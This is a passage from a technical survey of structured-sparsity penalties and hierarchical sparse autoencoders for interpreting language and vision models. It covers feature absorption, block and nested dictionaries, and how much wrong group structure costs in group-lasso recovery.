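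$$\lambda_k=\lambda_{\text{base}}\times 0.5^{\,k}.$$

EWG-SAE is meant to reduce absorption, which its designers attribute to penalizing all atoms equally. If the penalty inside each group is a sum of absolute values, EWG-SAE is a weighted lasso. The groups then only set the weights, and no term links a child to its parent.

The weights can still limit how far the child's atom tilts toward the parent's. In the corgi example, the tilt now stops when the cosine between the two atoms equals the parent's weight divided by the child's. That cosine is 0.5 if the parent's weight is half the child's, and 0.06 with the largest difference among five groups, a factor of 16. Broad atoms are also likely to end up in the lightly penalized groups, because they are active on more tokens and moving them there reduces the total penalty more. But moving a merged corgi atom into the parent's group would also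 reduce the penalty, so the protection against merging depends on that group being full.

Li and Ren report less absorption with good reconstruction, and they argue that negative correlations between groups confirm a hierarchy. If these are correlations between activations, they are weak evidence. Under the hierarchy rule, a child is active only when its parent is, so the two correlate positively. For example, if 40% of tokens are about dogs and 10% are about corgis, the correlation is 0.41. A negative correlation would be more typical of concepts that exclude each other, or of absorption.

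### Blocks of atoms

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group atoms into disjoint blocks of equal size, so that one block can hold a concept with several dimensions. They derive this design from a prior. Each block is zero with probability $1-\pi$, and otherwise its coefficients are spread uniformly over a ball of volume $V$. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimizes

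$$\tfrac12\|x-Da\|_2^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of active blocks}),\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\!\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\Big).$$

The penalty is higher for blocks that are rarely active, and it doesn't depend on the values of the coefficients inside a block. Minimizing this objective is NP-hard in general, so they built three block-sparse featurizers that approximate it:

- The vanilla version computes all blocks with a linear encoder and keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms.
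- The Grassmannian version selects blocks the same way, but its atoms are orthonormal within each block and its encoder reuses the dictionary's weights.
- The group lasso version applies group soft-thresholding to the encoder's output and adds the group lasso penalty to the loss.

The last version applies a classical penalty directly, but only with disjoint groups. All three versions allow negative coefficients, because a ReLU would restrict each block to a cone instead of its whole subspace.

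On synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The score favors blocks because a single atom can capture at most half the variance of a circle.

The main experiments used DINOv3, a vision model whose true concepts are unknown. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a given accuracy. These bits cover the list of active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Grouping atoms into blocks saves bits mainly by shortening the list. Specifying 64 active atoms out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits, but if the atoms are grouped in fours, specifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164. Larger blocks also leave less error but need more bits for their coefficients.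 The total was smallest with two to four atoms per block.

A separate measurement gave a similar result, with blocks of up to 16 atoms using only about three dimensions on average. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, one block covered curves of every orientation, whereas SAEs split these curves among many atoms.

These results are about vision. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong prior for language and expect hierarchical or overlapping concepts to need a different structure. Disjoint blocks can't represent the relation between "dog" and "corgi", whatever the data.

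### Blocks of unequal size

Concepts can differ in dimension, but the blocks all have the same size. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian version on 128 synthetic features, half of them lines and half curved shapes. To make the comparison with the SAE fairer, they grouped its atoms after training. Blocks explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, while grouped SAE atoms explained up to 65%, or 59% when features tended to occur together.

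They then tried 128 blocks of one atom, 38 of two and 90 of three. None of their four selection rules worked:

- Choosing the largest norms favored the three-atom blocks, which took over most of the lines.
- Dividing each norm by the square root of the block size favored single atoms.
- Subtracting a cost proportional to block size failed in a similar way.
- Replacing TopK with JumpReLU and a penalty on the number of active units also failed.

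The square-root rule is the TopK counterpart of the group lasso's usual weights, since group soft-thresholding with those weights keeps a block when its norm divided by the square root of its size exceeds $\lambda$. The weights correct for noise, which grows with block size, but a concept's strength need not grow in the same way. A three-atom block with norm 1 scores 0.58, so it ranks below a single atom with a coefficient of 0.6.

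Jerpelea and Ananthram found that the right mix of block sizes would give a lower loss than equal blocks, so the objective didn't prevent the autoencoder from learning that mix. Once a block had learned a feature early in training, moving the feature to another block would have raised the loss for a long time.

Even with equal blocks and exactly as many blocks as features, some shapes split between two blocks that held nearly orthogonal parts of them. A modified rule, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from largest norm to smallest and skips any that overlaps too much with one already chosen. It raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. Tournament Top-K could be harmful for nested concepts, because if a child's block shares directions with its parent's, it would keep only one of them, while the hierarchy rule requires both.

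### Blocks in language models

The closest design to a group penalty on language model activations is SASA, which Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) introduced in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. A flaw in the L1 penalty partly motivates the design. Suppose a concept fills the plane spanned by two orthonormal atoms and an activation has coordinates $(3,3)$. With $\lambda=1$, the lasso gives the code $(2,2)$ and an objective value of 5. Adding a third atom along the diagonal lowers the value to 3.74, which the group lasso reaches with only the original two atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction in the plane lowers the average lasso objective when the concept's values are spread evenly over a circle and $\lambda$ is not too large. Training can therefore lower the objective by splitting the concept among redundant atoms.

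SASA selects groups without penalizing the codes. In GPT-2 Small, it had 4,096 groups of six atoms and kept the 20 groups with the largest norms for each token. The loss also includes the nuclear norm of each group's decoder–encoder product, which is the sum of that matrix's singular values. Unlike the three group penalties, this term acts on the weights. It lets groups of equal size use different numbers of dimensions. On synthetic data, it reduced the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above 1, while groups for eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9.

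Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three SAEs without blocks on 300 million tokens, with 120 active coefficients per token. The table compares SASA with the best of the three SAEs on each measure:

| Measure | SASA | Best SAE without blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in families such as weekdays or colors | 23.9% | 46.4% |
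| Correct prediction of the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The family absorption score treats a whole SASA group as one unit but counts each SAE atom separately, which favors SASA. The prediction test is fairer because it allows every method up to six atoms. Reducing the group size from six to two raised family absorption to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's score. Mean first-letter absorption rose much less, from 11.3% to 13.9%, so most of SASA's improvement on first-letter absorption doesn't depend on large groups.

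SASA's groups also affect the model's behavior. In Mistral-7B, removing the subspace of a month group lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing control subspaces barely changed it. But a group has no atom for "month" itself, and one GPT-2 group combined days, months, years and seasons, so SASA keeps related values together without showing which concepts contain others.

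### Groups of image patches

A group can also consist of inputs. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) divide each image into regions of neighboring patches that attend to each other. They train a TopK SAE on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and add two penalties on how atoms spread over the regions.

Let $s_{jg}$ be the square root of the number of patches in region $g$ where atom $j$ is active. The group penalty adds up all the $s_{jg}$. The exclusive penalty first adds them over the regions for each atom, then squares the result:

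$$\text{group: }\sum_{g}\sum_j s_{jg},\qquad \text{exclusive: }\sum_j\Big(\sum_g s_{jg}\Big)^2 ,$$

up to constant factors. An atom that is active on nine patches of one region contributes 3 to the group penalty and 9 to the exclusive one. If the nine patches lie in nine regions, the contributions are 9 and 81. Both penalties therefore favor atoms that concentrate on one region. They use only whether an atom is active, not its coefficient, to avoid shrinkage.

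The group penalty is a group lasso on these active-or-inactive values, with one group for each atom-region pair. It resembles the way Sprechmann and colleagues coded several recordings together. The penalty doesn't restrict which atoms may be active together on one patch, so it can't express a concept hierarchy.

In layer 15, the average overlap between an atom's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the SAE still explained over 99% of the variance. The regions came from the same procedure as those in the penalties, so the score partly measures how well training met its own objective. An ablation also shows that only one of the penalties was responsible:

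| Penalties | Overlap with a region | Agreement between patches in a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive penalty improved the overlap but reduced agreement on active atoms among patches in the same region. Adding the group penalty only partly restored this agreement, which remained lower than with neither penalty.

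Liao and colleagues also report that, with the penalties, atoms active on both images and text responded to more coherent text, even though the penalties apply only to images. In layer 10, the text coherence score rose from 0.868 to 0.903. But the share of atoms active on both fell from 77% to 48%, so the improvement may partly reflect which atoms remained in the comparison.

### Nested dictionaries

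A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts hierarchy into the reconstruction error. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the atoms and choose several prefixes of increasing length. Each prefix must reconstruct the activation without the later atoms:

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\big\|x-D_{1:m}\,a_{1:m}-b_0\big\|_2^2 .$$

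Here $D_{1:m}$ contains the first $m$ atoms, $a_{1:m}$ contains their coefficients, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of prefix lengths. The first atoms appear in every term, so they have to be widely useful, while later atoms can specialize.

The prefixes in a Matryoshka SAE are the same sets as the ancestor groups of a chain. With those groups, the latent group lasso would allow a late atom to be active only when all earlier ones were, but a Matryoshka SAE allows any atom to be active alone. It also doesn't specify which early atom is the parent of a late one.

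The corgi example shows why the extra terms reduce absorption. Suppose the "dog" atom is in the first prefix and the "corgi" atom comes later. With the correct atoms, the first prefix reconstructs the dog part of a corgi token and leaves a squared error of 1. If the corgi atom absorbs the dog direction and the "dog" atom becomes inactive, the first prefix reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Complete merging reduces the L1 penalty on the full code by only $0.59\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.7. A penalty that strong would shrink coefficients of 1 almost to zero.

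Partial merging still occurs but becomes small. If the corgi atom points along $r+\delta p$, the error in the first prefix rises by $\delta^2$, while the L1 penalty falls by roughly $\lambda\delta$. The best $\delta$ is then about $\lambda/(2+\lambda)$, or 0.09 for $\lambda=0.2$. It goes to zero as $\lambda$ does, whereas under the tree penalty it stays near 0.31 however small $\lambda$ is.

This protection requires a prefix that contains the parent but not the child. In the largest experiment, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 atoms. More than half of all atoms came after the fourth prefix, so parent-child pairs among them had no protection. The first prefix also creates the conditions for hedging, because it has an atom for "dog" but none for "corgi".

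Bussmann and colleagues first trained a Matryoshka SAE on a synthetic tree, where parent atoms stayed active with their children, unlike in an ordinary SAE. They then trained on layer 12 activations of Gemma 2 2B for 500 million tokens and compared the result with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest coefficients over a whole batch so that the number of active atoms can vary by token. With 40 active atoms on average, the Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and needed one atom per first letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

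The improvement may not carry over to every setting. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 comparison, BatchTopK had the lowest full absorption of first letters among the three SAEs without blocks, while the Matryoshka SAE had the lowest family absorption. Their SAEs were smaller and had three times as many active atoms, either of which could explain the difference. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not ensure that the same useful features reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

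### Child atoms that run only with their parent

The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues enforces the hierarchy rule in its architecture. A top-level TopK encoder selects 32 parent atoms for each token. Each parent has its own small autoencoder, which runs only if that parent is selected. The small autoencoder projects the activation onto a few dimensions, selects one child atom and adds that child to the reconstruction.

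In the H-SAE, a child can be active only if its parent is, which is the hierarchy rule Jenatton and colleagues built into their penalty. The H-SAE applies this rule to a forest with two levels and allows only one active child per parent, which suits dog breeds better than topics that occur together. The encoder also uses a LeakyReLU, which returns small negative values where a ReLU would return zeros, so nearly every active parent has a child with a nonzero coefficient. A token about a dog of no particular breed would still get a breed, though probably with a small coefficient.

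The design removes one incentive for absorption because the limit of 32 applies only to parents. Coding a corgi as "dog" plus a child uses one of the 32 places, and so does coding it with a merged top-level atom. Under the tree penalty, by contrast, moving the merged atom to a free root always reduced the penalty.

The loss still creates a weaker incentive because it includes 0.1 times the error of the top level alone. Muchane and colleagues added this term so that parents would be meaningful and not merely switch their children on. In the corgi example, the term adds 0.1 to the loss on each corgi token with the correct atoms and nothing with a merged top-level atom. The loss also has a small L1 penalty and a term that discourages each parent's encoder from responding to other parents' atoms.

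They trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia text in many languages. An H-SAE with 64 children per parent reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE that needed four times the compute. Part of the advantage comes from having more active atoms, up to 64 per token (32 parents and 32 children) instead of 32. The H-SAE also had less first-letter absorption than the ordinary SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly with dictionary size. To test for duplicate features, they compared the eight strongest features for the same sentence in different languages. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 features differed, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

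The learned children aren't always subtypes of their parents. A "marriage" parent had children for engagement and divorce, and a "Bay Area" parent had one for Stanford. The gate guarantees that a parent is active whenever its child is, but it doesn't determine how their meanings are related.

### Greedy coding without groups

The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* is a useful contrast, because it has neither groups nor levels. Its encoder starts with the whole activation as the residual $\rho$ and repeats three steps:

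1. Find the atom $d_j$ with the largest inner product with $\rho$.
2. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution, giving $\rho-(d_j^\top\rho)\,d_j$.

If atoms have length 1, the residual after each step is orthogonal to the atom just selected. The next step therefore fits what that atom didn't explain, which suits a child concept that adds an orthogonal difference to its parent. The method guarantees orthogonality only to the latest atom, but in practice the residual was often nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

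This SAE preserved the relations within and between levels on the synthetic trees where other SAEs failed, including ones trained with hierarchical objectives. Users can run more steps after training, and each step can only reduce the reconstruction error. The experiments on real models used image and image–text models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, so they don't show how the method performs on language model activations.

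However, the greedy encoder doesn't enforce the hierarchy rule. Suppose the dictionary contains a "dog" atom with direction $p$ and a merged corgi atom with direction $(p+r)/\sqrt2$. For the activation $p+r$, their inner products are 1 and 1.41. The encoder selects the merged atom, which leaves a residual of zero, so "dog" stays inactive. Whether both atoms become active depends on the dictionary learned in training.

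Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) use a concept hierarchy in sparse coding for image classification in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*. They point out that methods without one can classify an image correctly but give an inconsistent explanation. Most results for the autoencoders above come from their own developers. The title of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) raises a separate question.

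### Why designers prefer gates and TopK

TopK avoids shrinkage, which the tree penalty applies most heavily to deep atoms. TopK also lets researchers set the number of active atoms or groups directly, whereas with a penalty they have to search for the $\lambda$ that produces that number.

Computation is another reason. Applying the tree's proximal operator once takes little computation, but a solver has to repeat it at every iteration. With 16,384 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, an SAE encoder needs about 67 million multiplications per token. A solver such as ISTA needs up to twice as many for each iteration, so a hundred iterations could take 200 times as many as the encoder. The matching-pursuit encoder has a similar drawback, because it compares the residual with the dictionary again at every step.

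A gate can save even more computation in a large hierarchy. The tree penalty's algorithm works from the leaves to the root, so it needs an input for every child, including those in branches it then sets to zero. The H-SAE works from the top down and computes only the children of active parents. With 16,384 parents and 16 children each, it has 262,144 child atoms, but projecting onto the subspaces of the 32 active parents and back adds less than 2% to the top-level encoder's compute.

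The saving has a drawback, because a top-down gate selects each parent using only the parent's own input. In the earlier example with inputs of 0.5 for "dog" and 2 for "corgi", the tree penalty kept both atoms because the child's large input made up for the parent's small one. A top-down gate drops both atoms if 32 other parents have larger inputs than "dog", unless the encoder for "dog" has learned to respond to corgis as well.

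Convexity is also worth less here than in classical problems, because its guarantee covers only the code for a fixed dictionary.

The tree penalty could still be used. The group lasso featurizer already uses group soft-thresholding as the activation function of a one-pass encoder. The tree's proximal operator could serve as the activation function instead, since it also needs only one pass, but it would still shrink deep coefficients and require inputs for all atoms.

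*Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2014) is the nearest precedent in language. It extends the tree penalty of Jenatton and colleagues to a forest that controls the order in which the dimensions of a word's code can become nonzero. The paper argues for the forest on the grounds that the lasso leaves the codes too much freedom to fit the noise in its data, which are word co-occurrence statistics. The method gives each word one code regardless of context, whereas a language model computes a new activation each time the word appears. The partial merging and free-root problems predicted for the tree penalty are therefore still untested on language model activations.

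## What happens when the groups are wrong

If the groups are wrong, a structured penalty can recover the support less accurately than the plain lasso. The damage depends mainly on whether the groups still allow the true support. The penalty loses some of its benefit if they do, but no value of $\lambda$ recovers the true support if they don't. A learned dictionary makes the errors harder to notice, because training fits the atoms to whatever tree the researcher supplies.

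### Seven errors

Each row of the table applies a proximal operator once, with $\lambda=1$. The two rows about group size use the ordinary group lasso with square-root weights. The last row compares those weights with equal weights. The other rows use the overlapping group lasso with descendant groups and unit weights.

| Error | Example | Input | Right groups | Wrong groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
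| Group too large | Atoms 1 and 2 share a group with 3 and 4 | 3, 3, 0.2, −0.1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1.59, 1.59, 0.11, −0.05 |
| Group split in two | Atoms 1 to 4 form two pairs | 2, 2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.23, 0.23 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Unrelated member | "Tax law" is a child of "dog" | dog 0.1, tax law 3 | 0, 2 | 0.05, 1.00 |
| Missing parent | "Corgi" has no link to "dog" | dog 0.5, corgi 3 | 0.26, 1.03 | 0, 2 |
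| Parent and child reversed | "Dog" is a child of "corgi" | dog 3, corgi 0.1 | 2, 0 | 1.00, 0.05 |
| Tree imposed on a DAG | "Penguin" has only "bird" as a parent | bird 2, swimmer 0.5, penguin 3 | 1.11, 0.19, 0.58 | 1.29, 0, 1.29 |
| Wrong weights | A single atom and a group of nine have equal weights | 1.5, and nine inputs of 0.5 | 0.5, nine zeros | 0.5, nine of 0.17 |

An oversized group excludes the true support, because atoms 1 and 2 can no longer be active without 3 and 4. It can also suppress a weak signal. With the input $(1.2,\,1.2,\,0.2,\,-0.1)$, the correct pair has a norm of 1.70, which passes its threshold of 1.41. The group of four has a norm of 1.71 but a threshold of 2, so the penalty sets all four coefficients to zero.

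If a tree places an unrelated concept such as "tax law" under "dog", "tax law" can be active only when "dog" is, so a token about taxes gets a small "dog" coefficient. Reversing a link, so that "dog" sits under "corgi", causes two errors. A poodle token gets a small "corgi" coefficient, and a corgi token with inputs of 0.5 for "dog" and 3 for "corgi" gets a "dog" coefficient of zero.

Splitting a group or omitting a link still allows every true support, but it also allows false ones. In the split group, the strong pair no longer helps the weak pair pass the threshold. If the link between "dog" and "corgi" is omitted, "corgi" can be active without "dog", as under the lasso. These errors reduce accuracy when the signal is weak, but may do no harm when every true atom has a large input.

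Wrong weights change which support the overlapping group lasso selects, but not which supports it allows. In the last row, the nine noisy inputs have a joint norm of 1.5, which exceeds the threshold of 1. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.6 would remove them, but it would also remove the true atom with input 1.5. With the latent group lasso, wrong weights can rule out a true support, as when fourth-root weights kept "penguin" active on tokens about ducks.

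Deleting small coefficients afterward would remove many of the false atoms, since none in the table exceeds 0.17. But even with the correct groups, the coefficient for "swimmer" on the penguin token is only 0.19, so a threshold would have to fall in a narrow range to separate false atoms from weak parents.

### The penguin in a tree

If "bird" is the only parent of "penguin", the groups are {penguin}, {bird, penguin} and {swimmer}. They allow six supports: the five that the all-parents rule permits and the false one with "bird" and "penguin" but no "swimmer". The table's example produces this false support because "swimmer" now has to pass its threshold alone, and its input of 0.5 is too small. With the DAG groups, the large penguin input keeps "swimmer" active.

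A chain from "swimmer" to "bird" to "penguin" would preserve both links, but it would not allow "bird" to be active without "swimmer". A sparrow token with inputs of 3 for "bird" and 0.1 for "swimmer" would then get a swimmer coefficient of 0.05. The researcher therefore has to choose between a tree that sometimes misses a true parent and this chain, which marks every sparrow as a swimmer.

Training the dictionary worsens the effect of the missing link between "penguin" and "swimmer". Suppose the directions for "bird", "swimmer" and the penguin-specific part are orthonormal, and a penguin token has a coefficient of 1 on each. The bird-only tree then gives a penalty of $\sqrt2+1+1\approx3.41$. If the penguin atom absorbs some of the swimmer direction while its bird part stays fixed, the penalty falls to a minimum of about 3.10. At that minimum, the atom has a cosine of 0.56 with "swimmer",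 and the swimmer coefficient has fallen from 1 to 0.32. With the DAG groups, the atom tilts only to a cosine of about 0.23, and the swimmer coefficient falls only to 0.76.

Another way to keep both links is to duplicate the penguin atom and put one copy under each parent. The penalty is then lowest, at $1+2\sqrt{1.25}\approx3.24$, when each copy has a coefficient of 0.5, compared with 3.41 when one copy has a coefficient of 1 and the other has 0. Both parents now have a penguin child, but the concept is split between two atoms at half strength. Any descendants, such as "emperor penguin", need copies too. Converting the whole DAG to a tree requires a copy of each atom for every path that reaches it from a root, which can be impractical if the DAG is deep.

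### How much wrong groups cost

Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, analyze disjoint groups that cover the true support but may also contain inactive atoms. Suppose $k$ atoms are active and $q$ of the $M$ groups cover them, each with $B$ atoms. In the terms used for activations, the squared error of the coefficients is at most of order

$$\frac{qB+q\log M}{d}\quad\text{for the group lasso},\qquad \frac{k\log p}{d}\quad\text{for the lasso}.$$

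The group lasso estimates coefficients for all $qB$ atoms in the active groups, including inactive atoms, but it searches over groups instead of single atoms. Its bound is better than the ordinary lasso's when $qB/k$ is much smaller than $\log p$ and $q$ is much smaller than $k$, and worse when $qB$ is much larger than $k\log p$.

The bound requires independent, roughly Gaussian noise and a penalty strong enough to dominate it. The dictionary must also nearly preserve the length of any code supported on a limited number of groups. This condition resembles restricted isometry and is often weaker than irrepresentability. It ensures that the coefficients are estimated accurately, but not that the support is recovered exactly.

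Huang and Zhang tested the prediction with 512 coefficients, 64 of them active, and 192 measurements. The table compares their two settings with two others. It uses their formula for the required number of measurements, $qB+q\log(M/q)$, with the unstated constant set to one. In the example runs, the error is the distance from the true code divided by that code's length.

| Groups in the penalty | Formula | Error in an example run |
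|---|---|---|
| Correct groups of 4 | 97 | 0.04 |
| Each correct group split into pairs | 131 | not tested |
| Single coefficients (the lasso) | 197 | 0.34 and 0.36 |
| Groups of 16, a quarter of each active | 267 | 0.67 |

Averages over 100 runs confirmed that the group lasso was better with the correct groups and worse with the large ones. The large groups contained only four times as many atoms as were active. This ratio is below $\log 512\approx6.2$, in the range where the bounds don't settle which method is better. The large groups failed because the 16 active ones contained 256 atoms, so even a researcher who knew which groups were active could not have determined their coefficients from 192 measurements by least squares.

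According to the formula, splitting a correct group does less harm because it adds no inactive atoms. If the groups are uncertain, it is therefore safer to make them too small than too large.

Unequal group sizes add a weighting problem. In another simulation, half of the 64 groups had one atom and the rest were large. With the usual square-root weights, the group lasso beat the lasso when some or all of the four active groups were large, but lost when all four were single atoms. Huang and Zhang doubt that adjusting the weights would solve this and consider tuning many of them impractical.

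The error bounds are upper limits, so comparing them can't prove that wrong groups do harm. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, prove it by finding the exact point at which recovery begins to fail. They consider two regression problems, which here correspond to two activations with separate codes. Each code has $k$ active atoms, and a fraction $\alpha$ of these are active in both. The penalty puts each atom's two coefficients in one group and adds up the larger absolute value from each group. It recovers both supports with high probability when $d$ is above

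$$(4-3\alpha)\,k\log\big(p-(2-\alpha)k\big)$$

and fails below it. The lasso's threshold is $2k\log(p-k)$. If $k$ is small compared with $p$, the logarithms are almost equal, so the comparison is between $4-3\alpha$ and 2. At an overlap of one half the group penalty has a factor of 2.5 and needs 25% more dimensions than the lasso. At nine tenths the factor is 1.3, a saving of 35%. The two methods are equal at $\alpha=\tfrac23$.

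The two codes use $(2-\alpha)k$ groups, and $\alpha k$ of these have both members active. At the break-even point, $\alpha=\tfrac23$, that is exactly half of the groups, so the group penalty helps only if at least half of the active pairs have both members active.

The theorem assumes random Gaussian dictionaries and nearly equal absolute values wherever an atom is active in both codes. If the two absolute values differ by more than $\lambda$ at every shared atom, Negahban and Wainwright show that their method for recovering the supports fails below a factor of $4-2\alpha$. The factor is 3 at an overlap of one half and 2.2 at nine tenths, so the penalty does worse than the lasso at every overlap short of 1. Groups can therefore match the supports closely and still be wrong about the sizes of the coefficients. This result depends on using the larger absolute value, so the same numbers need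 not apply to the Euclidean norm.

For a million atoms with 100 active, the lasso's threshold is about 2,760 dimensions. At an overlap of one half, the group penalty needs about 3,450. If the shared coefficients differ in size, it needs at least 4,140, slightly more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer. These figures are higher than the earlier estimates for plain sparsity because they are for exact support recovery from noisy data.

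### Hedging with single coefficients

A researcher who only partly trusts the groups can let individual coefficients bypass them. Jalali, Ravikumar and Sanghavi (2011), in *A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression*, write the two codes as a sum of a part with the group penalty and a part with the lasso penalty. Shared atoms can go into the group part and the others into the lasso part. In the same two-activation setting, the factor falls to $2-\alpha$, which is 1.5 at an overlap of one half and 1.1 at nine tenths. This is lower than with either penalty alone when $0<\alpha<1$, and it equals the lasso's factor at $\alpha=0$ and the group penalty's at $\alpha=1$. The proof again assumes that shared coefficients have similar sizes, so it doesn't show that splitting the codes protects against differences in size.

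Obozinski and colleagues note that this penalty can be seen as a special case of the latent approach, with each coefficient added as its own group. The same idea works for a hierarchy. If the latent groups are {dog} with weight 1 and {dog, corgi} with weight $\sqrt2$, adding {corgi} with weight 1.2 allows "corgi" to be active alone. When both coefficients are equal, the pair still gives a smaller penalty than the two single groups.

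The hedge fixes the tax law example. With "tax law" in the corgi position and inputs of 0.1 for "dog" and 3 for "tax law", the hedged penalty gives $(0,\,1.8)$, whereas the unhedged latent penalty gives $(0.05,\,1.59)$. But the hedge also weakens the hierarchy where the link is correct. When the child is strongly active, the unhedged penalty keeps the parent at any nonzero input, the hedged penalty requires an input above 0.75, and the lasso requires one above 1. A corgi token with a dog input of 0.5 therefore loses "dog" again. The weight on {corgi} controls how strongly the penalty enforces the link, and it has an effect only below $\sqrt2$.

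With disjoint groups, the sparse group lasso is the usual hedge. Cai, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Sparse Group Lasso*, prove that in the noiseless case it recovers the code exactly when $d$ is at least of order

$$q\log(M/q)+k\log(e\,qB).$$

The group lasso needs on the order of $q\big(B+\log(eM/q)\big)$ measurements, and the lasso needs on the order of $k\log(ep/k)$. Suppose $p = 1{,}000{,}000$ atoms form $M = 1{,}000$ groups of $B = 1{,}000$, and the $k = 100$ active atoms lie in $q = 5$ of them. With all constants set to one, the formulas give about 5,030 measurements for the group lasso, 1,020 for the lasso and 980 for the sparse group lasso. In this example, adding the lasso term to the group lasso reduces the number needed about fivefold, but adding the group term to the lasso reduces it by only about 4%.

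The theorem also requires a random dictionary whose atoms have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues between $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac32$. A parent and child with an inner product of 0.71, like "dog" and "corgi" in the earlier example, would give an eigenvalue of 0.29 or lower.

*Sparse-group SLOPE* (2023) measures another benefit of hedging, fewer false discoveries. SLOPE is a variant of the lasso that penalizes the largest coefficients most heavily. On pure noise, a version that could select only whole groups selected 208 variables on average. Allowing it to select single variables as well reduced this to 0.51, close to the lasso's 0.40. Groups caused only part of the difference, since SLOPE without groups selected 23 variables.

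Some researchers change the groups on purpose to save computation. *The non-overlapping statistical approximation to overlapping group lasso* (Qi and Li, 2022) replaces overlapping groups with disjoint ones, putting coefficients together only if they belong to exactly the same original groups. Each new group's weight is the sum of the weights of the original groups that contain it. Qi and Li prove that, under their assumptions, the approximation matches the original penalty in error rates and support recovery.

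For a tree with one atom per node, though, no two atoms belong to exactly the same set of groups, so every new group has one member. The animal chain's penalty becomes $|a_1|+2|a_2|+3|a_3|$, a weighted lasso that doesn't link the atoms to each other. With only "dog" and "corgi", the weights are 1 and 2, and inputs of 0.5 and 3 give $(0,\,1)$, so "corgi" is active while "dog" is not. The approximation can therefore have low average error and still violate the hierarchy rule on individual tokens.

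### Learned atoms adapt to the tree

The errors described so far involve atoms that already have meanings. When the dictionary is learned during training, the tree's nodes start without meanings, and the researcher specifies only the tree's shape. A concept such as "dog" cannot be misplaced until training assigns it to a node. Before then, the researcher can be wrong only about the number of levels, the number of children per node, and whether the concepts form a tree at all.

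Jenatton and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage. They observe that researchers rarely know enough about features to arrange them in a hierarchy, whereas learned atoms "will *self-organize* to match the prior". This is useful for reconstructing images, but it is a serious problem for finding out whether a language model has a hierarchy, because the atoms would fit the tree whether or not the model has one.

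A tree with broad concepts near the root and narrow ones near the leaves can come from the concepts' frequencies alone. Suppose two unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions and coefficients of 1 when active, and that one is active on 40% of tokens and the other, independently, on 10%. In a tree with one parent and one child, the average penalty is 0.58 if the common concept is the parent and 0.88 if the rare one is. The penalty therefore favors putting the common concept above the rare one, just as it would favor putting "dog" above "corgi".

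Checking how many codes obey the hierarchy rule doesn't reveal whether the tree is wrong either. With unrestricted signs, the penalty enforces the rule on nearly every code even if the tree is meaningless, so compliance isn't evidence about the language model. The tax law token, for example, obeyed the rule with a dog coefficient of 0.05.

A tidy learned tree is therefore weak evidence that the model organizes its concepts that way. The evidence would be somewhat stronger if parents had substantial coefficients on the tokens where their children are active, which the penalty doesn't guarantee.

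### What held-out reconstruction can reveal

A dictionary learned with the wrong tree should reconstruct new data less accurately, because its atoms can only partly adapt to the tree. If the tree forbids combinations that occur in the data, the code must include atoms that don't belong or omit ones that do. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, where the atoms were fixed, using the wrong groups gave nearly twice the lasso's error. A learned dictionary could show a similar effect if it had few spare atoms and the penalty were strong.

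In image experiments by Jenatton and colleagues, 13 trees of different shapes beat flat dictionaries of the same size on held-out patches. Each tree had a root with between 5 and 100 children, and each of those had two or three children of its own. At most one of these shapes could be the true hierarchy of image patches, so beating a flat dictionary shows that a tree penalty is useful, but not that the tree is correct.

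Reconstruction can also fail to detect a wrong tree for several other reasons:

- **The penalty is weak.** A tree always allows all its atoms to be active at once. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, any tree can reconstruct the data as well as a flat dictionary with the same atoms.
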